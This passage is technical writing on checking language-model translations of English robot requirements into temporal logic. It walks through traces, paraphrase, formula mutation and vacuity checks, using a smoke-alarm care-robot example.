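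Training seems to help somewhat. Siu and colleagues cite experiments by Vinter on Z, another specification language, in which years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training. Short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer reported better results for students on a specification course, who correctly interpreted 89% of symbols and 79% of logical implications in Z, but only 63% of incomplete operations. Changing the notation can also help. Greenman and colleagues found signs of improvement after renaming one language's "after" operator to "next_state".

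Newcomb and Ochoa suggest helping non-experts with a tool that draws formulas as timelines and with written explanations from the language model. These may well be useful, but their study evaluated the formulas and did not test whether non-experts could spot the wrong ones.

### A checking routine

A more reliable approach is to give people smaller questions than "is this formula right?" Suppose a language model translates "if the smoke alarm sounds, the robot calls for help" as "always, if alarm then call":

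□(alarm → called)

#### Example and counterexample traces

The engineer prepares a few short runs and asks the carer whether each is acceptable. The carer should answer before learning whether the run satisfies the formula, so that the answer is an independent judgment and not just approval of the formula's result.

| Run | Carer's answer | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| the alarm sounds and the robot calls at the same step | acceptable | true |
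| the alarm sounds and the robot calls one step later | acceptable | false |
| the alarm sounds and the robot never calls | unacceptable | false |
| the robot calls although no alarm sounds | unacceptable | true |

The disagreement on the second run shows that the formula is too strict about timing. Changing it to □(alarm → ◇called) fixes this, although the new formula still leaves out the rule's two-minute deadline. The disagreement on the last run shows that the carer wants a separate requirement against needless calls.

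Siu and colleagues and Greenman and colleagues both suggest that traces may help people, though neither study tested this. Traces are good at exposing missing operators and reversed implications. In the override example, a run in which e is true and the system permits an override would have revealed the mistake. Traces miss errors that don't show up in any of the chosen runs, so it helps to have a program generate runs on which two candidate formulas differ. Traces also can't expose a badly defined proposition. If *called* becomes true when the robot dials a dead phone line, every run in the table looks the same as it would with a correct definition.

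#### Paraphrase

Next, somebody who hasn't seen the original sentence translates the formula back into English. Here the result might be "whenever the alarm sounds, the robot calls then or later". The engineer compares the two sentences phrase by phrase, which is a good way to find omissions, the most common fault found in Newcomb and Ochoa's study. If the original had ended with "unless the user is cooking", the engineer would notice that the translation lacks those words.

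The paraphrase can reproduce an ambiguity instead of exposing it. "The alarm sounds until the user is out" is a natural paraphrase of *alarm* U *user_out*, but a reader can misunderstand it in both of the ways described above. The paraphrase should therefore state whether the alarm may continue after the user is out and what happens if the user never gets out.

The engineer can also reword the original sentence, translate it again and test whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, at least one translation is wrong. For example, one version of LTLGuard translated "every message is eventually delivered" correctly but turned "no message is left undelivered" into □delivered, which requires a delivery at every step. Equivalent formulas are weaker evidence that the translations are right, because both can contain the same error. Qwen on its own translated two wordings of the message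 requirement as □◇delivered, which requires deliveries to continue forever even if nobody sends any more messages.

#### Small changes to the formula

A program can make small changes to □(alarm → ◇called) and, for each one, find a run on which the original and the changed formula differ.

| Changed formula | Run that separates them | Original | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| alarm → ◇called | the alarm first sounds at step 2, and the robot never calls | false | true |
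| □(alarm → ○called) | the alarm sounds at step 1, and the robot calls only at step 3 | true | false |
| □(called → ◇alarm) | the robot calls, and no alarm ever sounds | true | false |

The carer then says which verdict is right. If the carer prefers the changed formula's verdict, the original is wrong or another requirement is missing. If nobody can decide, the English sentence was unclear. Choosing between two verdicts may also reduce the bias towards approval. Siu and colleagues recommend testing a similar idea, in which people choose the valid specification from several.

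This check works well for mistakes that people and language models make with single operators. It is much less useful for omissions, because changing the symbols in a formula doesn't add a missing condition. It can also miss a mistake that takes several changes to correct. A long formula has many possible changes, so somebody has to choose which ones are worth a carer's time.

#### Vacuous truth

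The last check concerns the formula and the system model together. Suppose the engineers forgot to include the smoke alarm's signal in the model, so *alarm* is false at every step. The model checker reports that □(alarm → ◇called) holds. But it would also report that this formula holds:

□(alarm → □¬called)

This formula forbids the robot from calling after an alarm. Both formulas are vacuously true, meaning they hold only because the alarm never sounds.

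To test for it, the engineer asks the model checker whether □¬alarm holds. The check should fail and return a counterexample in which the alarm sounds. If the formula holds, the alarm never sounds in the model, so the earlier result is no evidence of how the robot responds to alarms. The engineer then has to add the alarm to the model and recheck the original formula, which may reveal a real fault, such as a robot that never abandons its errand.

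The left side of the implication is also irrelevant if the right side is always true. A robot that calls for help every minute satisfies □(alarm → ◇called) even if it ignores the alarm. The engineer can check for this with □◇called. If that holds, the robot keeps calling whether or not there is an alarm, so satisfying the first formula doesn't show that it responds to one.

These tests don't show that the formula is correct, since a wrong formula can easily pass them. A test can also pass because of one unimportant run. If the alarm in the model sounds only while the robot is on its dock, □¬alarm fails as it should, but the test doesn't cover an alarm that sounds while the robot is carrying a hot pan. The engineer can test that case by checking □¬(alarm ∧ carrying_pan), which should also fail.

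Some vacuous results don't need fixing. A rule about gas leaks, for example, is vacuously true in a home without gas. But vacuity can make a runtime monitor's record misleading. A monitor that reports no violations in a year has tested the robot's response to smoke only if the alarm sounded that year, so it should also count the alarms.
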